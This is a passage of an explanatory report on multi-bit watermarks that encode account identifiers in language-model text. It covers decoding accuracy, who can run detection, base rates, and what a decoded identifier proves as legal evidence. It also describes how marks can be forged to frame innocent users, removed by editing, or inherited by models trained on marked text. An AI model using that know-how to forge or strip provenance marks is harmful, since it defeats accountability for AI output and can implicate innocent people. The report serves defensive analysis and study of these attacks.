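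*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Mistral-7B, another open model, and counted only messages recovered without error. For 32-bit messages in 200 tokens, MPAC recovered 7.3% of messages and XMark 3.4%. The two papers disagree about which method is better, but they used different models, settings and measures, so neither settles the question. At these recovery rates, neither method could reliably identify an account from a text of that length.

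### Error-correcting codes

Park and colleagues recovered 89.4% of the messages in the same test. Most of that improvement comes from an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that the decoder can correct mistakes. The extended Golay code, for example, turns 12 bits into a codeword of 24. Only 4,096 of the roughly 16.8 million possible 24-bit strings are codewords, and any two differ in at least eight places, so the original codeword is still the closest one when up to three bits are wrong.

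The redundancy makes each bit less reliable, because the same tokens have to carry twice as many bits. If each bit of a plain 12-bit message is wrong 5% of the time, the whole message is right in 54% of texts. Spreading the tokens over 24 bits raises the error rate to about 12% per bit, but the code recovers the message in about 66% of texts.

The decoder can do better if it keeps the vote counts. A decoder that first rounds each bit to 0 or 1 treats a vote of 100 to 99, which is close to a guess, the same as a vote of 100 to 0, which is nearly certain. Soft decoding instead picks the codeword that agrees best with the vote margins. *CORE-BREW* (2026) also uses soft decoding, converting each token into a log-likelihood ratio and giving zero weight to places where embedding the mark would have distorted the text too much.

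WeaveMark builds on an earlier scheme, BiMark, which splits the vocabulary in half ten times at each token. Each split, or layer, shifts some probability from one half to the other. The direction depends on a message bit combined with a pseudorandom coin flip, so the model's probabilities stay the same on average. BiMark uses all ten layers for one bit, while WeaveMark divides them among several, so each bit gets votes from more tokens. Later layers are less reliable (57% of votes were right in the tenth, compared with 72% in the first), so WeaveMark also shuffles which bits get which layers. The table shows the effect of each change on 32-bit messages in 200 tokens.

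| Scheme | Bits right before correction | Whole messages right |
|---|---|---|
| BiMark | 93.2% | 20.8% |
| With several bits per token | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| With shuffled layers as well | 96.7% | 55.9% |
| With an error-correcting code as well | 90.5% | 89.8% |

The code lowers bit accuracy by six points and raises the share of usable messages by 34.

At these rates, a 30-bit account number fits into about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Longer messages need more text. WeaveMark recovered 58% of 48-bit messages from 200 tokens and 93% from 400. But these tests used models that freely continued a passage, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that recovery would be worse for summaries and other constrained answers. Editing also makes recovery much less likely. When Park and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens with synonyms, the share of 32-bit messages recovered from 200 tokens fell from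 90% to 32%. When they replaced 20%, it fell to 3%.

### A decoder that needs the model's probabilities

All the decoders above work with the key alone. The decoder in *QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which it obtains by teacher forcing.

With coloured lists, some messages are harder to embed and read than others. Suppose the model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and each falls in a different list. If the message calls for the list with the first token, the model writes what it would have written anyway. If the message calls for a list with a 0.05 token, adding 2 to that token's logit raises its probability only to 0.28, so the decoder will probably record a wrong vote.

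QuantileMark lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and cuts the line into four equal bins. The key and the message select a bin, and the sampler draws a random point inside it and outputs the token at that point. Every message gets a quarter of the probability, and each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all messages.

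In the example, the token with probability 0.8 fills the first three bins and a fifth of the last one. The other three tokens lie entirely in the last bin. If the decoder sees one of these three, it knows the bin and learns two bits. If it sees the common token, it learns only that the last bin is less likely than the others. The decoder can't make either inference from the key alone, because it needs each token's position, which depends on the model's probabilities for all the tokens earlier on the line.

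Zhu and colleagues prove that a token with probability p can carry at most −log2(p) bits of information about the bin. For p = 0.8, that is 0.32 bits, regardless of the number of bins. Predictable text can therefore carry few bits per token, even when the decoder has full access to the model.

With a 24-bit identifier written into 300 tokens, QuantileMark decoded 98.9% of the bits correctly when the model continued news articles, compared with 97.0% for MPAC. On answers to everyday questions, where the model's choices were more predictable, QuantileMark decoded 95.0% correctly and MPAC decoded 87.7%. With 56 bits, QuantileMark's accuracy on the answers fell to 86.9%. The paper reports only bit accuracy. If errors were independent, 95.0% bit accuracy would mean that 29% of the 24-bit messages were decoded entirely correctly.

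QuantileMark's advantage over MPAC also depends on the text being intact. After Zhu and colleagues deleted 10% of the tokens from the news texts, QuantileMark got 87.1% of the bits right and MPAC 88.1%. Deletions change both the context that determines the bins and the probabilities that the decoder reconstructs. Wrong sampling settings did less harm. Accuracy stayed high when the decoder used a temperature anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 for text generated at 1.

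### Searching a billion candidates

A provider can also give every possible message its own pattern across the whole text, instead of dividing the text among positions. Every token then supports the entire message, but the decoder has to try every candidate message. Fernandez and colleagues do this by shuffling the vocabulary and then shifting it by as many places as the message's number. *Look It Up* (2026) reports that one such search recovers nearly 99% of 16-bit messages, but that decoding time grows exponentially with message length.

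The search also makes false matches more likely. Suppose a provider gives each of a billion accounts its own Gumbel-max key and tests a 200-token text under all of them. At the single-key threshold of 247, one unmarked text would match about a million accounts. To keep the chance of any false match at 1 in 1,000, the provider must limit the false-match rate of each test to 1 in a trillion, which raises the threshold to about 317.

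If all the accounts shared one key, the detector would easily recognise the earlier marked text, which scores 300 on average. With a separate key for each account, the provider needs a score of at least 317 to assign the text to an account, and only about one such text in seven reaches that. A threshold of 300 would be too low because the chance that at least one wrong account also scores 300 or more is nearly 30%.

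Longer text solves this problem. The average marked text reaches the threshold at about 260 tokens, compared with 50 when there is only one key. The threshold rises slowly with the number of accounts. For a 200-token text, it is about 297 with a million accounts and 317 with a billion.

The computation grows much faster. Testing a billion keys on a 200-token text requires 200 billion evaluations of the pseudorandom function, which takes more than half an hour at 100 million per second. MPAC avoids this by splitting a 30-bit message into 15 positions with four lists each, so its decoder keeps only 60 vote counts. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, decoding 250 tokens took about 0.09 seconds for both 8-bit and 32-bit messages.

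Splitting a message into positions also makes errors less damaging. An MPAC decoder that gets one position wrong can still get the others right, whereas a search over whole messages may confuse the right message with one that has nothing in common with it. The MPAC decoder can therefore list several likely messages by changing the digits it is least certain of. When Yoo and colleagues let the decoder name 16 candidates for an 8-bit message, the right one was missing in 2.4% of texts, down from 7.1%. An investigator would still need other evidence to choose among the 16.

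### Returning "no message"

A simple decoder that uses majority votes will output an identifier for any text, including text with no watermark. Error correction doesn't prevent this. A random 24-bit string has a 57% chance of being within three errors of a codeword in the extended Golay code, so a decoder that corrects up to three errors would find a message in more than half of unmarked texts, and one that always picks the closest codeword would find a message in all of them.

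The decoder therefore has to be able to report that a text carries no message. The obvious test, counting the tokens that fall in the winning lists, becomes less reliable as messages get longer. In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, lists fixed in advance would contain about 50 tokens in total. But the decoder picks the fullest list at each position, so by chance alone the winning lists hold about 65 tokens with four positions and about 79 with 16. The latter is almost as many as the 80 tokens in the correct lists for the marked text in the earlier example.

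Yoo and colleagues found that their detector missed more marked texts as the message got longer. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it found 99.4% of marked texts when the mark carried no message, 95.1% with 8 bits and 79.3% with 32 bits.

Park and colleagues avoid the problem by reserving two of the ten layers for a mark that does not depend on the message. The decoder first checks these layers with a single fixed test and reads the message only if it finds the mark. Because this leaves eight layers for the message, WeaveMark recovered 71% of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens, compared with 90% when all ten layers carried the message.

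Xu and colleagues instead measure how uneven the counts are, since the four lists should have about equal counts in unmarked text. With 8 bits in 150 tokens, their test detected 94% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 10%. That false positive rate is far too high for tracing authors, because one in ten unmarked texts would be assigned an account number. *SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests candidate keys one at a time and returns the best match only if it is statistically significant. Its algorithm uses a fixed significance level, which a provider would have to tighten as the number of keys grows.

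A test for the mark's presence cannot detect that the decoder has misread the message in a marked text. If someone replaces 10% of the words, for example, the mark may still be obvious while the decoder gets the account number wrong. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) calculates a statistical significance for each decoded bit, so a provider could reject messages with doubtful bits.

The provider can also guard against misreadings by adding check bits, which it computes from the rest of the message, like the last digit of a credit card number. A billion accounts use up 93% of all 30-bit numbers, so a random misreading would almost always match a real customer's number. Adding ten check bits lengthens the message to 40 bits, and fewer than one random misreading in a thousand then passes the check.

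## Does attribution require the provider to run the detector?

A provider that writes account numbers into its model's text is usually also the only party that can read them. Courts and platform moderators lack the key and, according to *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, "must accept the service provider's claim". The case for leaving detection with the provider rests on four premises:

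1. Reading an identifier requires the secret key.
2. Anyone who holds the key can also forge marks, so the provider cannot hand it out.
3. Reliably decoding an identifier long enough to name an account requires the model's probabilities, and only the provider of a closed model has those.
4. The identifier is just a number, and only the provider has the table that links it to an account.

If all these premises are true, the provider seems to have to run the detector, but the watermarking literature supports the premises about keys and probabilities only for particular designs. The premise about the table is inferred from how identifiers work, and it shows at most that the provider must look up the account.

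### Reading a mark without the provider's key

Gumbel-max, green lists and SynthID-Text all require the secret key for detection. With public-key watermarks, the provider needs a secret to authorise a mark, but others can check it with published information. In *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the provider signs a short registry record for each identifier. A verifier uses only public information to turn each token into a vote, then measures how well the votes fit each signed record. With 32-bit identifiers, the detector accepted at least 97% of marked texts after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse, and none of the controls. But the tests used only 30 prompts per configuration, so the actual false positive rate could be a few per cent.

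Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this design also allows forgery if anyone can compute the votes, because an attacker can then write text that fits an identifier already in the registry. If identifiers stood for accounts, the attacker could frame an account holder.

### A separate key for each verifier

*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the provider chooses who can detect the watermark. Each chosen verifier, such as a forensic laboratory, creates a key pair and gives the provider the public key. The provider generates a block of text and adds a digital signature that only the chosen verifiers can check.

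It then hides the signature in the text that follows. For each bit of the signature, the model writes a short run of tokens and the provider computes a one-bit hash of them. The model rewrites the run until the hash matches the bit, which takes about two attempts on average. A verifier recomputes the hashes to recover the signature and checks it with their own secret key, without the model. A dishonest verifier cannot forge a mark that fools another verifier whose key is safe.

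The signature has to survive intact, so the scheme guarantees detection only if a long enough stretch of text remains unedited. Digital signatures usually have hundreds of bits, and each bit takes up several tokens, so a short letter may not have room for one.

The scheme also leaves a verifier unable to prove to a court that a text is marked, even when the verifier is certain of it. This is because the verifiers can together produce a fake that nobody else can tell from a marked text, even with all the verifiers' secret keys. Huang, Zeng and colleagues include this "off-the-record" property on purpose, partly so that users can deny having used the model. A judge may still believe an expert witness, but would be relying on the expert's word rather than a mathematical proof. In an optional extension, verifiers can still detect the watermark on their own, and the provider alone can publish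 a proof that its model wrote the text.

### Sharing the key with a trusted party

For watermarks with a single shared key, the literature clearly supports the premise that a key holder can forge marks. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) calls a watermark unforgeable if forging it is infeasible for someone who does not know the secret key, so the definition does not cover forgery by someone who knows it.

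The risk that a verifier could use the key to forge marks doesn't mean the provider must keep the key to itself, because the provider can forge marks too. The question is whom a court or the public should trust with the key. Keeping the key secret also doesn't prevent every forgery. Milis and colleagues describe attackers who edit text that already carries a mark, for example by inserting a name into a defamatory sentence.

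The provider could give the key to an independent body, such as an accredited laboratory. *PVMark* (2025) warns that this body must keep the key confidential, because a leak would help attackers remove marks. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) objects that limiting access to selected third parties requires costly central infrastructure and raises concerns about fairness, transparency and antitrust law. A provider or regulator might decide against sharing keys for these reasons, but sharing is still possible.

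Liu, Zhao and colleagues prefer to let customers hold keys. In one example, a university pays a provider for summaries of restricted documents, and each summary carries a watermark made with a key that only the university's research team holds. If a summary leaks, the team can trace it without asking the provider.

With Yu and colleagues' SAEMark, a customer can even add the mark without the provider's help. The customer requests several versions of each sentence through the provider's ordinary interface. A separate open model measures a feature of each version, and the customer keeps the one closest to a target value derived from the key. With 50 versions, more than 99% of sentences have one that is close enough. Anyone with the key can later check the text using the same open model, but Yu and colleagues do not claim that the mark is unforgeable once others know the key. SAEMark helps a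 company trace its own documents but does not help trace threats or fraud, because people who want to stay anonymous will not mark their own text.

A provider can also limit the harm a shared key could do. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* notes that providers may assign a different key to each user. If the police have a suspect, the provider could give the expert only the suspect's key, which could not be used to frame anyone else. If the provider changes its keys every month, it could release only the key for the month in question.

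If the police deposit a copy of the text with the court before the expert receives the key, the expert cannot have forged the text. The provider's own staff could still have forged it, because they had the key all along.

A provider could also load its detection key into secure hardware at a forensic laboratory. Banks keep payment keys in tamper-resistant modules that calculate with a key but never reveal it. With such a module, the laboratory could test texts without learning the detection key or showing the texts to the provider. This use for watermarks is inferred from banking practice, and the laboratory would still have to trust the module and its software.

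### Decoding account numbers without the provider's model

*CORE-BREW* offers some of the clearest support for the premise about probabilities. Its encoder leaves highly predictable tokens unmarked, and its decoder needs the model's probabilities to identify them. The paper therefore describes the method as "most suitable for provider-side verification". QuantileMark's decoder also needs the probabilities.

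Other designs do not have this requirement. WeaveMark's decoder can usually read an account number from 200 unedited tokens with the key alone. Having the model's probabilities also does not guarantee good decoding. CORE-BREW got 89% of the bits right with 28-bit messages in 500 tokens, although it was tested on a much smaller model than WeaveMark was.

If a text is too short or too heavily edited for a key-only decoder, the provider can embed a shorter message. After Park and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens in 200-token texts with synonyms, WeaveMark still recovered 86% of 16-bit messages, but a much smaller share of 32-bit ones. If the provider had a billion accounts, about 15,000 would share each 16-bit number. Police could use the number to confirm or rule out a suspect they had found another way, but not to identify one.

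Investigators can also combine several texts. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the decoder pooled the tokens from two answers given to the same user. An expert could do the same with a series of short threats, but pooling threats from different accounts could produce a wrong number.

Even a decoder that needs probabilities may not need the provider's exact model. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lays the candidate tokens along a line and uses the message to shift the random point that selects one. Its decoder can estimate the probabilities with an open model from the same family as the original. It recovered more than 90% of messages of 12 to 36 bits from 200 tokens, taking about 0.05 seconds per text. The experiments used the open model families Llama, Gemma, BLOOM and Pythia. An expert investigating a closed model may not find an open model from the same family.

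Tests that only check whether a mark is present can also work with substitute models. *TextSeal* (2026) gives more weight to tokens where the model had more choice, and it estimates these weights with a smaller or compressed model from the same family. *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024) reports good detection with a smaller model from a different family, if it uses the same tokeniser. Neither result shows that a substitute model could decode an account number.

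An open model needs no substitute, but users who run it themselves can often switch off the watermark, so the text may not contain one to decode.

The provider of a closed model could offer an interface that returns probabilities for any submitted text. The expert needs only one probability per token to compute a Gumbel-max likelihood ratio. QuantileMark needs many more probabilities, possibly for most of the vocabulary at every step. Providers have a reason to refuse, since detailed probabilities make a model easier to copy.

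The expert would also have to trust the probabilities the provider returns. Honest errors in them mostly make the test miss marked texts. But a dishonest provider could use the key to return probabilities that give the most weight to the tokens that happen to fit the mark, which would make an unmarked text appear to be marked.

### Decoding, lookup and certification

Tracing a text to an account involves three tasks, which different parties can do. Decoding extracts a number from the text, and lookup matches that number to an account. Certification means assuring a court, or anyone else, that the number and the match are correct, and stating how likely an error is.

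Investigators already divide the work in a similar way when they trace an internet address. A website records the address a visitor used, the internet provider only has to look up which subscriber had that address at the time, and a court decides what the match proves.

A watermark's lookup table needs at least the identifier, the account and the dates when that account used the identifier. It should also record any changes the provider makes to its keys or message layout. Papers on multi-bit watermarks tend to assume that this table exists. Xu and colleagues, for example, define the message as a string of bits associated with a user ID, a timestamp or other information, and focus on recovering the bits.

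The provider may not have the whole table. Many people use a language model through another company's app, and the provider may know only which company sent the request. Only that company can then look up the user. Even the user's account may lead only to an email address and a payment card.

An identifier can also be readable without a table. Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe how songs from Apple's iTunes Store carried the buyer's name, email address or account ID as metadata that ordinary software could display. Text has less room, but a short username could fit into a long passage. At WeaveMark's recovery rate for 48-bit messages in 400 tokens, an 800-token text could carry 96 bits, enough for roughly 13 characters, and a detector would recover every bit about 86% of the time. But anyone who could decode the mark would learn who had requested each text, so a meaningless number protects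 users better.

A provider can replace the table with a second secret key that encrypts each account number into an identifier of the same length. It could give the detection key to a laboratory and the second key to a court registry. The laboratory could then decode identifiers without learning whose they are, and the registry could decrypt them into account numbers but could not read a watermark itself. This is an inference from standard encryption, and the watermarking papers do not propose such a system.

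The provider, or a body it authorises, can decode the text and attach a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the detector correctly. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the key. The proof covers only the decoding, so it will still be valid if the lookup table links the decoded number to the wrong account.

### An expert with a 600-word threat

Suppose a court appoints an expert to examine an anonymous 600-word threat (about 800 tokens). The kind of watermark determines what the expert needs to detect it.

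| Needed from the provider | Zero-bit mark | Model-level identifier | Account-level identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection key and exact method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's probabilities | No | No | Only for some designs |
| List of model numbers | No | Yes, but it can be public | No |
| Entry in the account table | No | No | Yes |
| Records of the account holder | No | No | Yes, to name a person |

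The exact method includes the tokeniser, how many preceding tokens the function uses and the treatment of repeated phrases. If the watermark encodes an identifier, the method also includes the message layout and its error-correcting code. All entries assume a shared-key watermark. The expert may not know which company's model to suspect and might need keys from several providers.

The key is enough to detect a zero-bit Gumbel-max mark, as Lattimore notes for this method in general. If the threat is 800 tokens long and has the same mix of free and forced tokens as the earlier worked example, the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is about 890, and marked texts score 1,000 on average. The expert would detect more than 99.9% of such texts, compared with 58% at 200 tokens, so the extra length makes up for the missing probabilities. The result points to the provider's model but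 not to a user.

A model-level identifier adds the model's version. The list of version numbers doesn't identify anyone, so the provider can publish it in advance, and the expert then needs only the key. The expert can also check the version's release date, since a model released after the threat arrived cannot have written it.

The expert can still decode an account-level identifier. A 30-bit account number with ten check bits is shorter than the messages that WeaveMark usually recovered from 400 tokens, so 800 unedited tokens should be enough. The expert could deposit the decoded number with the court before asking the provider which account it belongs to, and would not need to show the provider the threat.

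If the police already have a suspect, the court can order the provider to disclose only that suspect's identifier and compare it with the deposited number. This reveals nothing about other users.

Naming a suspect helps even more if each account has its own Gumbel-max key instead of a message. Searching a billion keys with a 1 in 1,000 chance of any false match raises the threshold to about 1,016, which only about 30% of texts like this one reach. If the expert tests only the suspect's key, the threshold is 890 again, and more than 99.9% reach it.

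The lookup may fail even when the decoding succeeds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for disclosing personal data and bars companies from keeping it in identifiable form for longer than they need it. If the provider has deleted the table entry, the expert cannot link the correctly decoded number to a person. If a foreign company holds the entry, the court may have to ask authorities abroad for help.

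### Where the dependence on the provider comes from

The four reasons for relying on the provider have different origins, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Reason to rely on the provider | Origin | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reading requires a secret key | Design | The literature supports this for shared-key marks, but public-key designs avoid it |
| A shared key allows forgery | Mathematics, for shared-key marks | The literature supports this; that no outsider can have the key is a judgement about trust |
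| Decoding requires the model's probabilities | Design | The literature supports this for some watermarks and contradicts it as a general rule |
| The number requires a lookup | Records and privacy law | Inference; the watermarking papers mostly assume that a table exists |

There is therefore no mathematical reason that the provider must run the detector. If the watermark uses a shared key, anyone the court would trust not to forge a mark could run the detector. The provider's cooperation is hardest to replace in the lookup, where the court needs a single entry from the provider's records rather than the provider's judgment of the text.

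## What an extracted identifier proves and what it does not

Suppose the expert in the threat case decodes an account number, and the provider's table matches it to a customer. To conclude that this customer wrote the threat, the police still have to accept six claims, any of which can be false even if all the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Evidence that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
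| The text carries a mark | Chance | A stricter threshold, or marks in other texts from the same source |
| This key produced the mark | Repetitive text that scores high under many keys | Ordinary scores for the same text under other keys |
| This provider's model wrote the text | A forger, or another model that learned the mark | A copy of the answer in the provider's records |
| The output went to this account | A misread or forged identifier, or an error in the table | A logged request from the account at the right time |
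| This person used the account | A colleague, a relative or a thief | Sign-in, device and location records |
| This person is the author | The model only edited or translated the text, or someone else reused the output | Drafts, prompts and version history |

If each of the six claims has a 95% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. A tiny p-value strengthens only the claims about the mark and the key. Even if chance would produce the score once in a billion texts, someone other than the customer, such as a teenage son, may have typed the prompt.

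The watermarks of two of the largest providers, Anthropic and OpenAI, currently trace text no further than the model. Anthropic states that neither its watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The claims about accounts are relevant to the multi-bit watermarks in the research literature, and to any provider that adopts one.

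### Chance and base rates

An investigator needs to know what share of flagged texts are marked. That share depends on the detector's error rates and on how common marked texts are among those tested. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The table shows what would happen if a university ran a detector with these rates on 10,000 essays.

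| | 5% of essays marked | 0.5% of essays marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked essays | 500 | 50 |
| Marked essays that the detector flags | 400 | 40 |
| Unmarked essays that the detector flags | 95 | about 100 |
| Share of flagged essays that are marked | 81% | 29% |

In the last column, about seven in ten flagged essays carry no mark, even though the detector is the same in both cases. A positive result is 80 times as likely for a marked essay as for an unmarked one, so it raises the odds of a mark 80-fold. When 0.5% of essays are marked, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 80 to 199, a probability of about 29%.

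When marked texts are rare, reducing false positives does more to make a positive result reliable than catching every mark does. Suppose a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 but cut detection to 60%. With 50 marked essays among the 10,000, the detector would flag 30 marked essays and about 10 unmarked ones, so a positive result would be right about 75% of the time.

Testing another text can help even more. If the detector also flags a second essay by the same student, the probability rises from 29% to 97%. This assumes that the student used the marked model for both essays or neither, and that the detector's errors on the two are independent. The errors would not be independent if both essays contained the same template.

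When OpenAI held back an earlier watermark, it was concerned that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong identifications across a large volume of texts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it*. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes a 1% rate as unlikely to be good enough for education.

A positive result is more convincing when the text was already under suspicion. If a teacher has good reason to put the chance that an essay is marked at 30%, a positive result raises it to 97%. But the 30% has to come from evidence gathered before the test, and a teacher who has already seen the result will find it hard to estimate that figure honestly.

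### Other sources of the same mark

A high score can also come from repetition in the text, as with the Wikipedia passage full of line breaks. An expert can check for this by scoring the same text under many random keys. If several of those keys give similarly extreme scores, the cause is repetition rather than the provider's key.

Text that matches only the provider's key may still come from another model. Gu and colleagues showed that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to write watermarked text. Someone using a small model trained on Claude's answers might therefore produce text that tests as Claude's without ever using Claude. If those answers also carried an account number, the decoder would probably return the number of the account that collected them.

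An expert also needs to know when the provider used the key, for which products, and who had access to it. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the key has not leaked, because text forged with the real key is almost indistinguishable from genuine text.

A stored conversation is the best corroboration of which model and account produced the text. If the provider finds the text in the customer's history, the case no longer depends on the watermark, which served to narrow the search. But the provider may have deleted the conversation by then, or never kept it.

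### Tests that recognise forged marks

A forger without the key usually has to learn the watermark's pattern from a collection of marked texts, which contains only some of the possible word combinations. Gloaguen and colleagues use this limitation to detect forgeries. Genuinely marked text follows the key at common and rare combinations alike, while forged text tends to fit the key better at common ones, which the forger has probably seen.

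Their main test therefore checks whether each token is green and how often it appears with the tokens before it in a large collection of web text. A correlation between the two suggests forgery. Genuine text can also show some correlation, because common phrases are predictable and predictable words carry little of the mark. To correct for this, the provider has its own model write a new marked continuation of the suspect text's first 25 tokens, then compares the correlation in the two texts.

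The null hypothesis is that the mark is genuine, so at a 1% error rate the test wrongly calls 1 genuine text in 100 a forgery. At that rate, Gloaguen and colleagues detected between 16% and 62% of forged texts of 500 tokens, depending on the forgery method and the watermark's settings. At 3,000 tokens, they detected more than 90% in every setting. The error rate also stayed under control when people had edited the genuine texts.

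But 3,000 tokens is about 2,250 words, far more than a typical threat or email. An investigator who knows that several texts come from the same source can pool them to reach that length. With a single short text, the test will miss many forgeries, so passing it is weak evidence that the mark is genuine.

The researchers give no theoretical guarantee, and they expect that forgers who adapt their methods might avoid leaving these traces. The test is also not designed for genuine marked text with a few words changed. The comparison needs the provider's model as well as the key, so the provider would normally have to run it. A simpler version that works without the model was reliable with only one watermark setting, where it detected 27% of forgeries at 500 tokens and 97% at 3,000.

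Providers can also prepare for forgery when they generate the text. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, the provider picks one of several keys at random for each answer, so genuine text should fit exactly one key. A forger who cannot tell which key marked which answer learns a mixture of the marks, and the forged text tends to fit several keys. The paper also describes a scheme by Zhou and colleagues that combines a coarse signal, which makes the watermark easier to detect, with finer signature bits for checking whether the text is intact.

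These defences were built for watermarks that carry no identifier, and forging an account number is more serious than forging one of those. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) showed in *Pin It on Anyone* that someone without the key can make a text decode to an innocent user's identifier. They consider this a direct threat for models with public weights and one limited to insiders for closed models.

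An account number extracted from a text is a reason to check the account's records, but is too weak by itself to convict or expel anyone. If someone forged the watermark, an innocent account holder could not prove it from the text, because the number would look valid and the mark would look real. Check bits catch accidental misreadings, but a forger can aim for a number that passes the check. A guilty account holder can also falsely claim that the mark was forged. To settle the dispute, a court needs evidence from outside the text, such as a log of a similar request from the account shortly before the text appeared.

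### From the account to a person

Suppose five people in a small office share one subscription. Even a perfectly decoded account number identifies only the office. The provider's sign-in records may show which device sent the request, and the office's records may show who was using it.

If the account may have been stolen, the sign-in records are even more important. A login from an unfamiliar device or country supports the holder's denial, while logins from the holder's own phone weaken it. But someone else may have borrowed the phone, or used malware to control the computer remotely. A watermark doesn't solve these problems, which are common to digital evidence.

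An identifier can also point to a company that has never seen the text. If a retailer's customer service assistant, which runs on a provider's model, produces a threat, the account number identifies the retailer. The same is true of specialist legal software. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note by the US law firm Holland & Hart, quotes the attorney and engineer Mauro Messias, who points out that the legal applications Harvey and Legora use Claude, and that the mark comes from the model, not the application. A law firm that has no contract with Anthropic can therefore file a brief with Claude's mark in it.

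An extracted identifier can be traced only as far as the developer if the developer sends all its traffic through one account and keeps no record of which user caused which request. A provider could let developers attach a number for each end user, but the watermark would then have to carry a longer message.

### From a person to an author

Even if complete records show that the customer generated the text, they don't establish whether the customer or the model is its author. Anthropic writes that its key can be used to answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" A mark cannot be used to distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this", and it has no bearing on ownership or legal responsibility. Anthropic's help page calls a detected mark a "not fully conclusive" signal.

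Whether a detector flags a proofread essay depends on how many of its words the model chose. Suppose a student writes a 600-token essay and asks the model to fix the grammar. If the model freely chooses only 30 tokens, each with probability 0.5, the Gumbel-max score rises by only 15 on average. The threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is about 79 above the average for unmarked text, so the detector would flag fewer than 1% of such essays. If the student asks for a better style and the model freely chooses 300 such tokens, the score rises by 150 on average and the detector flags nearly all of the essays, even though the argument and the research are still the student's.

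A watermark does not prove that EU law required the text to be marked. The AI Act does not require marking when a system only assists with standard editing, and the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic marks such text anyway, because it applies the watermark at the level of the model.

A translation carries the full watermark because the model chooses every word. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English, the English version may score as high as a paper Claude wrote from scratch. The dated Portuguese draft would show that the researcher wrote the original, but the watermark test examines only the English text.

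Someone may also change a text after the model has written it. Suppose a detector finds the mark in about 95% of marked 400-token reference letters in which half the tokens are free choices at probability 0.5 and half are forced. If someone replaces one 40-token sentence in such a letter with a false accusation, the detector still finds the mark about 88% of the time. Testing the sentence separately doesn't help, because the detector would recognise only about 4% of genuine marked sentences of that length. The expert can say that the letter is probably marked, but not whether the model wrote the accusation. Comparing the letter with a stored copy of the original answer would reveal the change.

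The author of a document may not be the person who generated a passage in it, because text can be copied from elsewhere. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude’s Watermarks and their Legal Sector Impact* (2026) raises the case of a lawyer who copies AI-written passages from an old contract into a new one, possibly unaware that a model wrote them. If the passages carried an account number, it would identify whoever generated them, perhaps years earlier at another firm. An expert can test the document section by section to locate the marked part, then search older documents for the same wording.

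*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) concludes that even a technically perfect watermark might correlate poorly with how much a person contributed intellectually. For example, a scientist who supplies the data and the argument but lets a model write the sentences produces marked text, while someone who takes an idea from a chatbot and writes it up in their own words produces unmarked text.

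### What a missing mark shows

Machine-written text can lack a detectable watermark because it is short, paraphrased or from another company's model. Anthropic also mentions that the text may come from a Claude model that predates the watermark, or that someone may have mixed it into other writing.

In the example where 5% of essays are marked, an essay that the detector does not flag still has about a 1% chance of being marked, assuming nobody edited the essays. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. At that rate, a negative result lowers the chance that an essay is marked only from 5% to about 4%.

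A negative result shows even less about whether a machine wrote the essay. Suppose models wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 essays, but only 500 came from the model whose watermark the university can test for. If the test detects 80% of those 500, a negative result only lowers the chance that a model wrote the essay from 20% to about 17%.

A missing mark is more informative when someone claims to have an unedited answer from a particular model. Suppose a user publishes a 400-token answer and says that a marked OpenAI model wrote every word. OpenAI's detector found about 95% of marked psychology passages of that length. If the claim was as likely to be true as false before the test, and the answer's wording could have varied about as much as the wording of those passages, a negative result lowers the claim's probability to about 5%. The investigator would first have to confirm that watermarking was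 switched on.

### Watermark results as evidence

How much a mark proves in a dispute depends on the rule allegedly broken. Holland & Hart report that some American judges require lawyers to disclose any AI assistance, others require them to certify that they have checked AI-generated material, and others rely on lawyers' existing duties. Under a rule that requires disclosure of any assistance, a genuine mark is relevant even if Claude only polished the brief, but it does not show whether the lawyer checked the citations. Holland & Hart conclude that watermarking could become "an audit tool, but not an authorship test".

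US courts may not get common rules soon. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

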